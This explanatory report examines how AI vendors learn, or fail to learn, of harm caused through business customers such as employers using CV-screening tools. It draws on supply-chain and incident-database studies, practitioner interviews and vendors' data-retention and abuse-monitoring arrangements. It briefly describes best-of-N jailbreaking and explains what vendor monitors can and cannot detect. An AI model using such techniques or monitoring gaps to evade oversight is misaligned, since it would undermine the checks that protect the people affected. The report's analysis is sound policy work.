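# How AI vendors learn, or fail to learn, about harm caused through their business customers

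## From the vendor to the person affected

Companies sell much of their artificial intelligence to other organisations, which use it to make decisions about other people. An employer buys software to sort job applications, a hospital buys a model that flags patients at risk of sepsis, and a bank buys a credit-scoring system. The *vendor* is the company that sells the AI model or AI-based software, and the *customer* is the organisation that buys and uses it, which laws often call the deployer. *Downstream harm* is harm that occurs where the customer or its clients use the system.

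A vendor may not learn that its system has harmed someone, because that person deals with the employer, hospital or bank and may not know the vendor exists. The *feedback gap* is the difference between the harm a system causes and the harm its vendor learns about. It matters because the vendor is often the only party able to repair the fault, and an unrepaired fault recurs at every other customer.

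*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations, from chipmakers to the businesses that use finished products. The map is densest around the large model developers and omits private deals, so it is probably least informative about the far end of the chain, where an employer deals with a job applicant.

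### The parties to a rejection

A CV-screening tool involves nearly all the relevant parties. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) divides its work into five stages. Parsing extracts the facts from a CV. Representation learning turns the text into vectors, lists of numbers that let a computer compare the CV with a job description. Scoring measures how closely the two match, or uses a large language model to generate a recommendation. Shortlisting ranks the applicants, and a recruiter then makes the final decision. The European Union's AI Act classifies these tools as high-risk.

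Each stage may come from a different company. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an illustrative chain in which a program that reads scanned pages feeds a text-extraction tool, which feeds a model that predicts candidate quality, which feeds the hiring tool. Real vendors publish lists of comparable suppliers. Pinpoint, which sells recruitment software, names Affinda for CV parsing, Amazon Web Services (AWS) for hosting and Anthropic for AI functions. Its competitor Greenhouse names OpenAI as a host of the language models in its AI features. HireVue, in an archived privacy policy, lists AWS as the service that gives its Match & Apply feature access to models from Amazon and other companies. This kind of service is a *reseller cloud*, a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock through which customers use another company's model.

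A typical chain then looks like this, though some software vendors buy directly from the model developer and skip the cloud.

| Party | Has a contract with | Evidence it may hold | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Reseller cloud | The model and its test results | CVs, scores, hiring decisions |
| Reseller cloud | Model developer, software vendor | Traffic on its servers, if it keeps any | What happened after the output |
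| Software vendor | Reseller cloud, employers | Scoring method; scores from many employers | Whether a rejected applicant was suitable |
| Employer (the customer) | Software vendor, recruiter | CVs, cut-off scores, decisions | The reasons behind a score; other employers' results |
| Recruiter (the end user) | Employer | The ranked list | Much knowledge of the CVs near the bottom of it |
| Applicant (the affected person) | Nobody in the chain | Their own record; the rejection | Score, cut-off, often the fact of automated screening |

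To show that a rejection was wrong, somebody has to know that the applicant could have done the job and that the tool ranked them low for a bad reason. The applicant knows they could have done the job, but only the software vendor, if anyone, can work out why the tool ranked them low. The applicant has no contract with the vendor, though they can still go to court, as Derek Mobley did against the hiring-software vendor Workday. The employer deals with both and holds the CVs and the decisions, but it finds out how good its choices were only from the people it hires. If the tool ranks a strong applicant 300th and the employer doesn't hire them, the employer's results won't show the mistake.

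Companies further up the chain see even less. As Hopkins and colleagues point out, the owner of a component generally knows its direct suppliers, sometimes the suppliers' suppliers, and rarely the whole network. A cloud provider that resells a model can also deliberately limit what its developer sees. AWS copies a developer's model into accounts that only the Bedrock team operates, so the developer sees neither prompts nor outputs. For certain models, however, AWS requires customers to accept a setting that lets AWS share their data with the developer.

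Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) go further in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, arguing that no single party could audit the complete hiring system even if everybody cooperated, because each sees only the segment it controls. That may overstate the case, since parties that pooled their logs would see much more than they do now. Their evidence, a literature review and a reading of three laws, explains how the blind spots arise but doesn't measure how often they matter. But the everyday situation they describe follows directly from who has a contract with whom. The employer is legally responsible for a tool it cannot inspect, while the vendor controls the tool but sees little of its effects.

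### Malfunction, misuse and permitted use

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident as any event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to certain harms. Which of the three led to the harm matters a great deal to a vendor, because each leaves different evidence.

A *malfunction* is a failure of the system to do what its vendor built it to do. Suppose the parser misreads CVs with two columns and drops the applicant's most recent job. Anyone who compares the output with the CV can see the error, and the employer has good reason to report it because it is paying for something that does not work. Harm from malfunctions is therefore the kind a vendor is most likely to hear about without asking.

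*Misuse* is use that breaks the vendor's rules. For example, a recruiter might instruct the tool to mark down everyone over fifty. If the tool does this, the recruiter has good reason to keep quiet, and no one else knows what happened. The vendor is therefore unlikely to learn of the misuse from a customer complaint, but it can sometimes find it in the traffic, where the instruction may be readable.

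The hardest case is harm from *ordinary permitted use*, in which the software works as designed and nobody breaks a rule. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a parser, a ranking algorithm and an employer's cut-off score that each look unbiased separately but discriminate when combined. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, a selection rate for one group below 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group counts as evidence of adverse impact. If two successive filters each pass women at 85 percent of the rate for men, each clears that threshold when an auditor tests it separately. But together they pass women at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 percent, of the rate for men, which is below the threshold.

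In such a case, the harm exists only as a difference between groups. There is no error message, and no forbidden instruction in the logs, so someone must count outcomes by sex, race or age to find the harm. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors may lack reliable demographic data, or any legal right to use what applicants supply.

### A worked example: 400 rejections and two reports

The following figures are invented. A vendor sells a CV-screening tool to 50 employers, and a fault in the tool causes it to reject 400 applicants wrongly, eight per employer. A quarter of the 400 suspect an error. A fifth of those who suspect one complain to the employer. The employers pass on a tenth of the complaints to the vendor. The number of reports that reach the vendor is

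400 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2.

The employers do not see the pattern either. They receive 20 complaints in total, an average of 0.4 each. If those complaints fall at random, about 33 of the 50 employers receive none, 14 receive one, and three receive two or more. A personnel department that has turned away hundreds of people and hears from one of them has no reason to suspect the software. Only the vendor, which serves all 50 employers, can put the cases together, but it can expect only two reports, and at these rates there is roughly a one in seven chance that it receives none.

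Complaints from people who were correctly rejected make the valid ones harder to identify. Suppose the same tool correctly rejects 20,000 people and one in 200 of them complains. If the same share of those 100 complaints reaches the vendor, it receives ten more. Its support staff now have twelve complaints, two of them well founded, and no obvious way to tell which.

Real rates will differ from these, but because the steps multiply, the step with the lowest rate offers the most room for improvement. The vendor would receive eight reports instead of two if every wronged applicant suspected an error, ten if everyone who suspected one complained, and 20 if employers forwarded every complaint. The example also assumes a malfunction, which applicants have at least some chance of noticing. With a bias that arises from permitted use, the share of wronged applicants who suspect an error could be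 close to zero, because a single applicant cannot observe a difference between groups.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for the public databases that collect news of AI failures. For a harm to appear in one of these databases, it must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive and reach a person who reports it, and the report must be picked up and judged within scope. This paper too treats the losses as multiplying from stage to stage.

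### What two studies of incident databases found

Those databases are the best public source on how harm is distributed along the chain, and vendors can also use them to learn from one another's failures. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents, with 4,743 attached reports, that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. The developer and deployer were both known in 71.5 percent of incidents. They were the same organisation in almost 45 percent of all incidents, which leaves a little over a quarter in which they were different organisations. Neither was known in 9.4 percent, and four-fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes.

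The pattern varies with the kind of victim. When a system harmed its own users, the developer and deployer were often the same company, as with social media feeds or Tesla's driver assistance. Job applicants belong to a group that Richards and colleagues call participants, people who encounter an AI system only because they want something else, such as a job or a purchase. For this group, the developer was a third party in 25 percent of incidents, about the same as in the database overall. In another 32 percent, the press coverage did not reveal who the developer was, so a reader could not have told the developer that its system was at fault.

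Richards and colleagues also looked for public replies from the companies responsible. They found none from the developer in cases where a third-party business had deployed a big technology company's language model. Only 48 of the 962 incidents had any report tagged as a response, so this is at most a hint that developers feel less obliged to answer for a customer's use than for their own.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) sorted 499 incidents from the same database and a second one, the AIAAIC Repository, by who suffered and what went wrong. Most incidents harmed people or groups who had not used the system. Problems of use were by far the most common, at 301, of which 198 involved malicious use. Failures of development and evaluation, such as false statements by a chatbot, numbered 118. Problems of use mostly hurt someone other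 than the user, while technical failures mostly hurt the user, who is well placed to complain.

Hiring fits this result only loosely. Deepfakes account for much of the malicious use that Li and colleagues counted, and using a voice-cloning program for fraud is very different from using a licensed tool to screen job applicants. The result also doesn't hold for AI in general. Li and colleagues cite an analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents across all types of AI, in which the great majority of victims were direct users. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, but differences in method may also contribute. They coded their incidents by hand and assumed the worst plausible outcome where reports left the harm unclear, while Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify theirs.

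Both 2025 studies depend on what journalists choose to cover. Richards and colleagues warn that the press favours surprising and controversial events, that volunteers submit only a small fraction of what the press prints, and that nearly all of it is in English. By 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, only 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. Li and colleagues add that a database of single events will miss harm that builds up over months.

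A larger sample has not solved this problem. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,001 incidents up to September 2026 and still found that the sources over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The records named no company as provider or deployer in 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of misuse. Of the 1,901 incidents they could match to the securities filings of American-listed companies, the companies themselves had reported only 33.

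The press record probably undercounts harms that pass through a business customer, as in the hiring example. Developer and deployer differ in a little over a quarter of the incidents it contains, and that share is more likely to be too low than too high. When a famous chatbot insults a student, the press reports it, and the maker's name is on the screen. The 400 rejections would involve no single event, few of the victims would know they had been harmed, and the supplier's name would appear on none of the letters. Among the harms least likely to enter any database, Mengesha and colleagues include a similar case, in which a credit-scoring model penalises residents of certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

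## Why vendors hear mainly from buyers

A vendor could ask applicants, or at least the recruiters who read its rankings, how well its tool works, rather than wait for a rejected applicant to complain. But interviews and surveys suggest that AI developers talk mostly to the organisations that pay them, sometimes to users, and rarely to anyone else. This is partly because of how companies divide the work of building software and partly because of where their money comes from.

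### Engineers at a distance

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, universities and open-source projects. The companies ranged from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers. Nearly all the interviewees accepted that AI can do harm, but they almost always thought dealing with it was the job of somebody further up or down the supply chain.

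Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to *modularity*, the practice of building a large program out of self-contained parts. A programmer who uses a part needs to know only what goes in and what comes out, and whoever wrote the part can ignore what other people build with it. This makes sense in engineering because it lets many people work at once without getting in each other's way. Widder and Nafus argue that engineers extend the habit from code to people, and come to treat customers, and anyone the customers might harm, as somebody else's responsibility.

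People in the chain who worked furthest from any particular use tended to call their work neutral. One compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels. Another engineer had built translation demos from existing components and published them for others to build on. He knew the translations could be biased, but he expected the next engineer to deal with that, and he placed the "final responsibility" with the client who puts the service into operation. He seemed to Widder and Nafus to be stating what he believed was a fact, rather than excusing himself. An engineer who believes that the client has final responsibility has little reason to ask the client how things turned out.

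The technical lead at a company that sold virtual-reality software to defence clients was much closer to the users. He worried about flaws in the code because they would make his company look bad. But programme managers, whom he called "the buffer", handled the customers, and he was glad to have them. When he did have to join a customer conversation, he saw it as a fault in the process that the company should fix. Programme managers can pass on what users tell them, but engineers then hear only what the managers select, and a manager whose job is to keep a client happy will probably select what matters to the client.

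The way a company divides responsibilities can also keep knowledge from the people who need it. One user-experience researcher talked to customers and thought his knowledge might have been useful in the company's ethics assessments, but he said that engineers usually filled them in and that it was not his role. Another interviewee spent no time on responsible AI because nobody had told him to.

Growth makes contact even harder. One designer knew all the current clients of his company's machine-learning framework but expected to lose track of them if there were 10,000. The virtual-reality company had met most of its customers in person, which its technical lead said "doesn't scale". A third interviewee had built a system on a customer's own site and had no way of knowing what the customer did with it after the prototype. If these cases are typical, the feedback gap widens as a vendor gains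 customers, and a fault in its product can then harm more people.

In one case from the study, an engineer did see the people her team's system would monitor. The client had asked for what it called object tracking, but the training videos she watched showed garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night. She realised the system would record their rests as time spent doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person who looked at the videos.

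The study records how a small group of engineers, recruited partly through existing contacts, saw their duties shortly before ChatGPT appeared. It cannot show how often news of harm failed to get through. But Hopkins and Booth (2021) found a similar attitude at different companies in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*. They interviewed 17 people, most of them at start-ups and smaller firms. Five thought a biased model could still be safe because a human would notice a bad result and overrule it. One of the five, at a medical diagnostics start-up, called the model's blind spots low-risk because the worst outcome was a $300 procedure instead of a $50 to $60 one. Hopkins and Booth reply that the patient might not agree, and that companies make such judgments without checking them against what affected people say. In the hiring example, the recruiter is supposed to catch the model's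 mistakes, but recruiters seldom read the CVs near the bottom of the list.

### The client as a stand-in for the user

A company that sells to other organisations can easily confuse the client with the user. For *Human-Centered AI Design in Reality* (2022), Hartikainen, Väänänen and colleagues interviewed one practitioner at each of 12 Finnish companies that develop AI, ten of them with fewer than 250 employees. Eleven of the 12 said they based their designs on users' needs. But six learned about those needs from the client, usually through one contact person, four worked them out inside the company, and only two observed or spoke with the people who would use the system. Eleven left users out of early testing, and three talked about the client when the interviewer asked about the user.

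Some of the interviewees' reasons for not talking to users are sensible. It takes money and time, and one interviewee saw no point in asking people what chatbot they wanted before anyone knew whether it was technically possible. Five thought the client's involvement was enough, but clients were often poor guides. Nine of the 12 interviewees reported trouble communicating with clients, because many knew little about AI or got their expectations from the media and science fiction.

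The contact person for a CV-screening tool might be a head of personnel who neither works through the ranked list nor applies for the jobs. The vendor would then learn about applicants from someone who hears about them from recruiters. The Finnish interviews concern planning and design, so they don't show how the companies handled complaints once the product was in use. Still, a vendor that spoke to no users during development probably has nobody to call when it wants to know how the product is doing.

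### More contact with users since 2023

Newer research gives a more favourable picture. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In research from before 2022, practitioners said contact with end users was important, but there was little sign that it happened. Studies since 2023 describe companies that involve users in testing, audits and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Some development teams now work with customer-service staff to feed reported incidents into their audits, and some keep internal databases of failures that users report.

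This contact still reaches few people like the rejected applicant. Deng and colleagues use "end users" to mean people who use the product directly. The other outsiders they most often found involved were domain experts, such as doctors, and the workers who label training data. Companies also tend to contact end users only after settling the main features, and often do so through user-experience researchers. The buffer that the technical lead described in 2022 therefore still exists in many places, though the people in it may now be looking for problems.

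Feedback forms inside a product are more direct. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that many of them ask for details only when the feedback is negative, which suits a vendor looking for faults. It also warns that some of the accompanying information is in policy documents, where the difficulty of finding anything may discourage users. But an applicant whose CV goes through an employer's screening tool never sees such a form.

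For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) asked 130 practitioners about one system each had worked on and interviewed ten of them. Fifty-eight percent had involved typical end users in development. Thirty-two percent said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11 percent had involved any of those people. So at least two-thirds of the teams that knew their system affected non-users had consulted none of them. Twenty-eight percent said their system affected the general public, and 4 percent had involved members of the public.

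Kallina and colleagues then tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group if they expected to affect it. They found no significant difference for users, affected non-users or the public. So few teams involved the last two groups that the test could easily have missed a modest difference, but it would probably have detected a strong one. The practitioners' reasons for seeking people's views fit this result. The most common was to understand people's needs (58 percent), and 41 percent wanted a better fit with customers' expectations. Only 11 percent wanted to give the people affected a say.

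These percentages are rough because the researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants that could not filter for AI practitioners, and relied on screening questions instead. The interviewees had volunteered for further research on the subject, so they were probably more interested in consulting people than most of their colleagues are. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only three observed practitioners at work, so some of the improvement since 2023 may be in what practitioners say rather than what they do. Most of the studies also concern older predictive systems, so they are relevant to a tool that scores applicants but provide little evidence about the companies behind today's large language models.

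Companies that want to hear from affected people also face practical obstacles. Deng and colleagues found that many struggle to recruit people from particular groups, especially marginalised ones, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data.

### The accountability horizon

A vendor has to know who the affected people are before it can ask them anything. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see along its supply chain. An organisation generally knows the parties it deals with directly, and it may know whom those parties deal with in turn. Beyond that, it may not know who is involved or where the data goes.

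In the hiring chain, the applicant is four steps from the model developer, after the reseller cloud, the software vendor and the employer. A developer that can see only two steps down the chain can see the software vendor but not the employer. If the software vendor buys directly from the developer, the developer can also see the employer, but still not the applicant.

The software vendor is better placed, because the applicant is only two steps away. But it may still not know whether a rejected applicant was suitable. Confidentiality clauses and data retention limits can further reduce what it can see.

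Customers also have a limited view of the suppliers further up the chain. A customer that notices a strange result may be unable to tell which component caused it or who supplied that component, and so may not know where to report it. The chain can also vary from case to case, because data may take a different route depending on what it contains. A scanned CV, for example, might pass through a text-recognition service that a typed one skips. Even an accurate list of suppliers may therefore not show which of them handled a particular application.

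Many laws and guidelines rely on risk management, but Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody can reliably assess an AI system's risks. Doing so requires knowing both how the system was made, which the vendor knows, and what people are using it for, which the customer knows. Deng and colleagues describe the same split in generative AI, where the separate company that built the application may hold the sensitive data a provider needs to test its system for bias.

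Companies can learn more about how their products are used if they make the effort. Cobbe and colleagues suggest technical monitoring for misuse and "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out, which would tell a vendor who is buying and for what purpose. They concede that monitoring would let a vendor see only a step or two further along the supply chain. They also say that a company cannot easily decide which records to keep if it does not know who might later ask it for an explanation.

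Their argument rests on how cloud services and contracts work, and they did not measure how much particular companies can see. The distance is also partly the vendors' choice. When they wrote, AI services typically made few checks, if any, on customers' identities or intentions. If vendors can decide how much to find out, it matters whether they have a reason to find out little.

### Whether vendors gain from not knowing

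One likely reason vendors hear mainly from buyers is that buyers pay them and the people affected do not. Looking for harm to applicants takes staff time, brings in no revenue, and may irritate a customer who would rather not discuss it. One engineer Widder and Nafus interviewed said that his company was already losing customers, and he did not want conversations about ethics to hold up the rest.

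Learning of a fault can also burden a vendor, which must then repair it, warn its customers, or explain later why it did neither. Courts deciding negligence claims commonly ask what a company knew or should have known, and a file of complaints is good evidence of what it knew. Cobbe and colleagues add that providers write their service agreements to keep control of a product, including the right to change or withdraw it, while disclaiming responsibility for the results of its use. Many providers also describe themselves as data processors. In European data protection law, a processor handles data only on a customer's instructions and has fewer duties than the customer. A company that wants to keep that status has some reason not to look too closely at what its customers do.

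Companies may not welcome bad news. Eight of the ten practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed said the findings from consulting people could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests, and seven said the findings could conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed. One said "we're going to get answers we don't want" and described pressure to obtain answers that suited management. When he identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, his managers responded only to the prospect of bad press and its effect on the company's numbers.

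None of this shows that companies avoid information to escape liability. The motives these practitioners described were careers, pride and sales. In the same survey, legal risk mostly encouraged companies to ask questions. Twenty-eight percent of respondents gave meeting legal requirements as a reason for consulting people, and on average they ranked it second among their reasons. But they may not have been consulting the people affected. One interviewee wanted domain experts to give their "professional OK", which protects the company without telling it much about the people its system harms. Ignorance is also an unreliable defence wherever a court can ask what a company should have known. The argument about who pays therefore seems stronger to me than the one about liability. Vendors have little reason to look for harm, but the evidence that they deliberately avoid learning about it is thin.

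Concern for its reputation can give a vendor a reason to look into harm to people other than its buyers. An engineer in the study by Widder and Nafus said his company had dropped a customer after widespread press reports that the customer was using its software unethically. He explained that public opinion of a company's morals affects its profits. But the problem was already public when the company acted. Fear of scandal can persuade a company to look for problems early, and Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often use this argument to win their managers' support. According to several of the studies they reviewed, it can also produce work that is mainly for show. A supplier has less to fear from bad publicity if its name never appears on what affected people receive, such as a rejection letter.

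The need to keep customers is a stronger incentive, and some vendors depend heavily on keeping them. The research firm PitchBook (2026) put business customers' share of Anthropic's revenue at 80 percent in June 2026. It estimated the company's net revenue retention at 140 percent, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spent $140, even after subtracting what was lost from those who left. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that those customers can leave at any time, while the company has committed to paying billions for computing.

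A vendor in that position has every reason to listen to its buyers, but it will hear about what bothers them, such as price. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the chief executive of one business described the risk of companies switching to cheaper models as "existential". In the worked example, the employer lost eight suitable applicants, but if it still filled its vacancies, it would have no reason to cancel its contract over them.

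Customers can still get a vendor to pay attention to harm to other people if that harm also puts the customers at risk. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which work on explaining a model's outputs gained support inside companies once customers asked for it. Similarly, an employer that fears a discrimination claim might ask its vendor for selection rates by sex and race, giving the vendor a commercial reason to calculate them.

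Vendors also seek information because they want to make a good product. One company in the study by Widder and Nafus offered its software both as a free open-source release and as a download that required an email address. An interviewee preferred requiring an email address because the team then knew who its users were and could contact them. After trials with users, another team changed the design of a body scanner it was developing. Such contact works well for finding malfunctions that users can see, but much less well for finding bias, because a recruiter who still gets a list of good candidates has no sign that the product needs improving.

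## What vendors can see of their customers' use

A vendor that seldom talks to recruiters, and almost never to applicants, could still learn something from the traffic through its system. It can inspect only as much of that traffic as its contracts and technical settings allow, and the two largest American model developers changed theirs in 2026.

### One request

Suppose an applicant's CV reaches the screening tool. The software vendor's server combines the job description, the CV and an instruction to score the match from 0 to 100 into a *prompt*, the input text for the model. It sends the prompt to the model developer through an *API*, a connection that lets one company's program use another's. The model returns a score of 62 and two sentences of explanation. The server passes the score to the employer, whose cut-off is 70.

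The developer can hold at most the prompt, the output and the details of the account that sent the prompt. That account belongs to the software vendor, so requests from all 50 employers in the earlier example may arrive under one name. The cut-off and the rejection are recorded on other companies' computers.

OpenAI offers its customers several arrangements for handling the data from such a request. By default, it saves the prompt and the response in *abuse monitoring logs*, along with the results of its *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful or harmless. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. During that time, OpenAI could look up what its model wrote about this applicant.

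OpenAI's customers can apply to limit what it stores about their use. Under *modified abuse monitoring*, OpenAI leaves prompts and responses out of its abuse monitoring logs. *Zero data retention* (ZDR) does the same and also turns off some of the storage that product features rely on. Even under ZDR, uploaded files and batches of requests can stay on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes them. A software vendor that scored CVs overnight in batches might therefore leave copies there, although OpenAI stores them to make the feature work and not to look for misuse.

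Under ZDR, a developer's automated systems still examine each request as it arrives. OpenAI also treats billing records, usage statistics and the templates for structured answers as system data rather than customer content. A template with fields for "score" and "reason for rejection" would make a tool's purpose fairly plain. However, OpenAI cannot go back to an old request when somebody complains about it. OpenAI makes customers with either restriction responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules.

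All these arrangements have one exception. American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps any image its classifier flags as such for human review, whatever the customer's settings. It makes no similar exception for other harms, such as discriminatory scores.

Often the software vendor has already chosen the arrangement for the applicant's employer. Databricks, which sells data-management software, uses zero data retention (ZDR) for the AI assistants in its products and tells customers that its model partners keep nothing, "even for abuse monitoring". Rules about where data may be stored also push customers toward restricted arrangements, because a customer that wants OpenAI to store its data outside the United States must first get approval for one.

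| Arrangement | Where the text goes after the answer | What the model developer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Default logs | Developer's servers, for up to 30 days | Prompts, outputs, classifier results, account details |
| Modified abuse monitoring | Left out of the abuse logs; some features still store it | Each request as it passes, by automated check; account and usage data |
| ZDR | Nowhere, if the feature is eligible | Each request as it passes, by automated check; account and usage data |
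| Reseller cloud | The cloud's servers, if it keeps anything | Whatever the cloud agrees to pass on |
| Customer's own machines | The customer's machines | Nothing, unless the customer sends it |

The last row includes conventional software that a customer installs on its own computers, and models with *open weights*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without contacting its developer. The developer then doesn't know how many requests the customer makes or what they contain.

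Developers with no access to content can still use business records, as Microsoft did when press reports led it to investigate the Israeli military's use of its cloud. These records can show who bought a service and how much they used, but they would not show that a CV-screening tool had scored anyone wrongly.

### What a reseller cloud passes on

A cloud provider that resells a model can run it itself, so a customer's request may never reach the developer. The provider then checks the traffic and decides, within its agreement with the developer, what to report.

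Amazon's cloud company, AWS, has changed its account of what it checks and shares, so the date of each version matters. According to the April 2026 version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the checks were fully automated, and AWS neither stored prompts and outputs nor shared them with model developers. It could, however, share anonymised classifier metrics. Anthropic might learn from such metrics what proportion of requests to its Claude models contained incitement to violence, but it could not use them to identify the customers responsible or read any of the requests.

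In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required 30 days of data retention for it. The Context's *Mythos Has a Hidden Price* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers had to turn retention on to use the model. Bedrock had stored nothing before, but now there was a month of traffic to share. This made the setting described earlier, through which AWS can share customers' data with a developer, much more important.

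By 17 October, AWS had stated in the documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud that it would store all traffic to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, for up to 30 days and would not share it with Anthropic. An AWS employee might read requests that a classifier flagged. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS would keep only the flagged traffic, and it exempted OpenAI's open-weight models altogether. AWS warns that its services can vary by region, so these terms may not apply elsewhere. But Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, updated since the release of Fable 5.2 in November, also states that retained Bedrock data stays in AWS.

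AWS keeps suspicious Bedrock requests because of Anthropic's own rule, but under these terms Anthropic cannot read them. If AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the customer's account to ask for an explanation, and it may suspend a customer that does not reply. Anthropic may never learn what its model did unless AWS tells it.

Who handles the data differs on other services that offer the same model. Amazon also hosts a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data itself. On Google's cloud, the data stays with Google. Microsoft analyses prompts and outputs on its Foundry service for harmful content and for patterns that suggest customers are breaking its rules, although its larger "managed" customers may apply to modify this monitoring. A software vendor that moved its CV-screening tool from one of these services to another would change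 which company could investigate a complaint, probably without the employer or the applicant noticing.

### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic's retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026 for two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards and is generally available, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners. Anthropic already kept data from its consumer products, so the rule mainly affected businesses with zero data retention (ZDR). To use the new models, they had to allow their prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days.

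Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A system that checks each request and then discards it can block most attempts without detecting that they are related. Anthropic also named state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, where the individual steps may look harmless.

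By default, no one at Anthropic can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it through a controlled process, for instance when an automated system flags something. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years.

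*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. So did the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models and did not want to expose its private test questions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy rules, including European data protection law. European law permits companies to store personal data if they have a legal basis and protect it, so this claim is too strong. But a hospital or law firm may have promised its own clients that no outside company would keep their files, and it would have to renegotiate those promises before using the model.

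Neither account gives the number of customers lost, but Anthropic expected to lose some. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing (PSP). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts Anthropic's main technical point, that serious risks may only appear across several interactions, but promises to look for them without giving OpenAI staff access to the text. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools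 can detect in a later one.

The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. At the start of September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers and consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with ZDR.

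The episode supports the argument that vendors listen to buyers. Customers objected to a safety rule and got it redesigned in about 12 weeks. The objections came from organisations whose secrets were at stake, and Anthropic says it consulted their security, product, compliance and delivery teams. Job applicants, patients and borrowers also have an interest in who can read their files, and sometimes in whether anyone can investigate what a model did with those files. Anthropic does not mention consulting any of these groups.

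### Who holds the data, the keys and the alerts

Both systems let software examine a period of traffic as a whole without giving the developer's employees access to it. They differ mainly in what the developer receives.

| | OpenAI's PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The customer; or OpenAI, in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account, if it chooses this option |
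| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| Who receives alerts | The customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets a reduced one | The customer |
| What the vendor learns | The category and severity of the activity | Not specified publicly beyond the fact that no employee has to review the text |
| Position in November 2026 | In OpenAI's documentation, for approved customers | Still to come, with temporary ZDR for eligible customers |

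Suppose a thief steals a software company's password and uses its OpenAI account to plan a break-in at another company. Under PSP, the automated system would identify a pattern across several requests and send OpenAI a signal giving the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI could use the signal to decide whether to restrict the account, but it could not read the conversations. The software company would have the complete alert and its own records, and could choose to share them with OpenAI, perhaps to appeal a restriction.

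Under EFS, Anthropic's automated systems would analyse the stored traffic and send any flags directly to the software vendor. Anthropic says the system would look for serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has obtained a customer's login details. The customer's security team would then decide what to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer therefore needs staff to handle the alerts.

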